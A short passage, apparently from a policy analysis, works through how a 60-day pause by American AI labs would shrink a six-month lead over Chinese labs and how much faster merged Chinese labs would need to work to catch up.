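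A four-month delay is two-thirds of a six-month lead, though it is short compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. If all American labs waited 60 days, decisive capability arrived four months later, and Chinese labs kept their old pace, the gap would shrink to about two months even if Beijing merged no labs. If Beijing also merged its labs by month 6, it would need to raise their research speed by only about 20% to catch up, compared with the doubling required in the basic model at W = 12.
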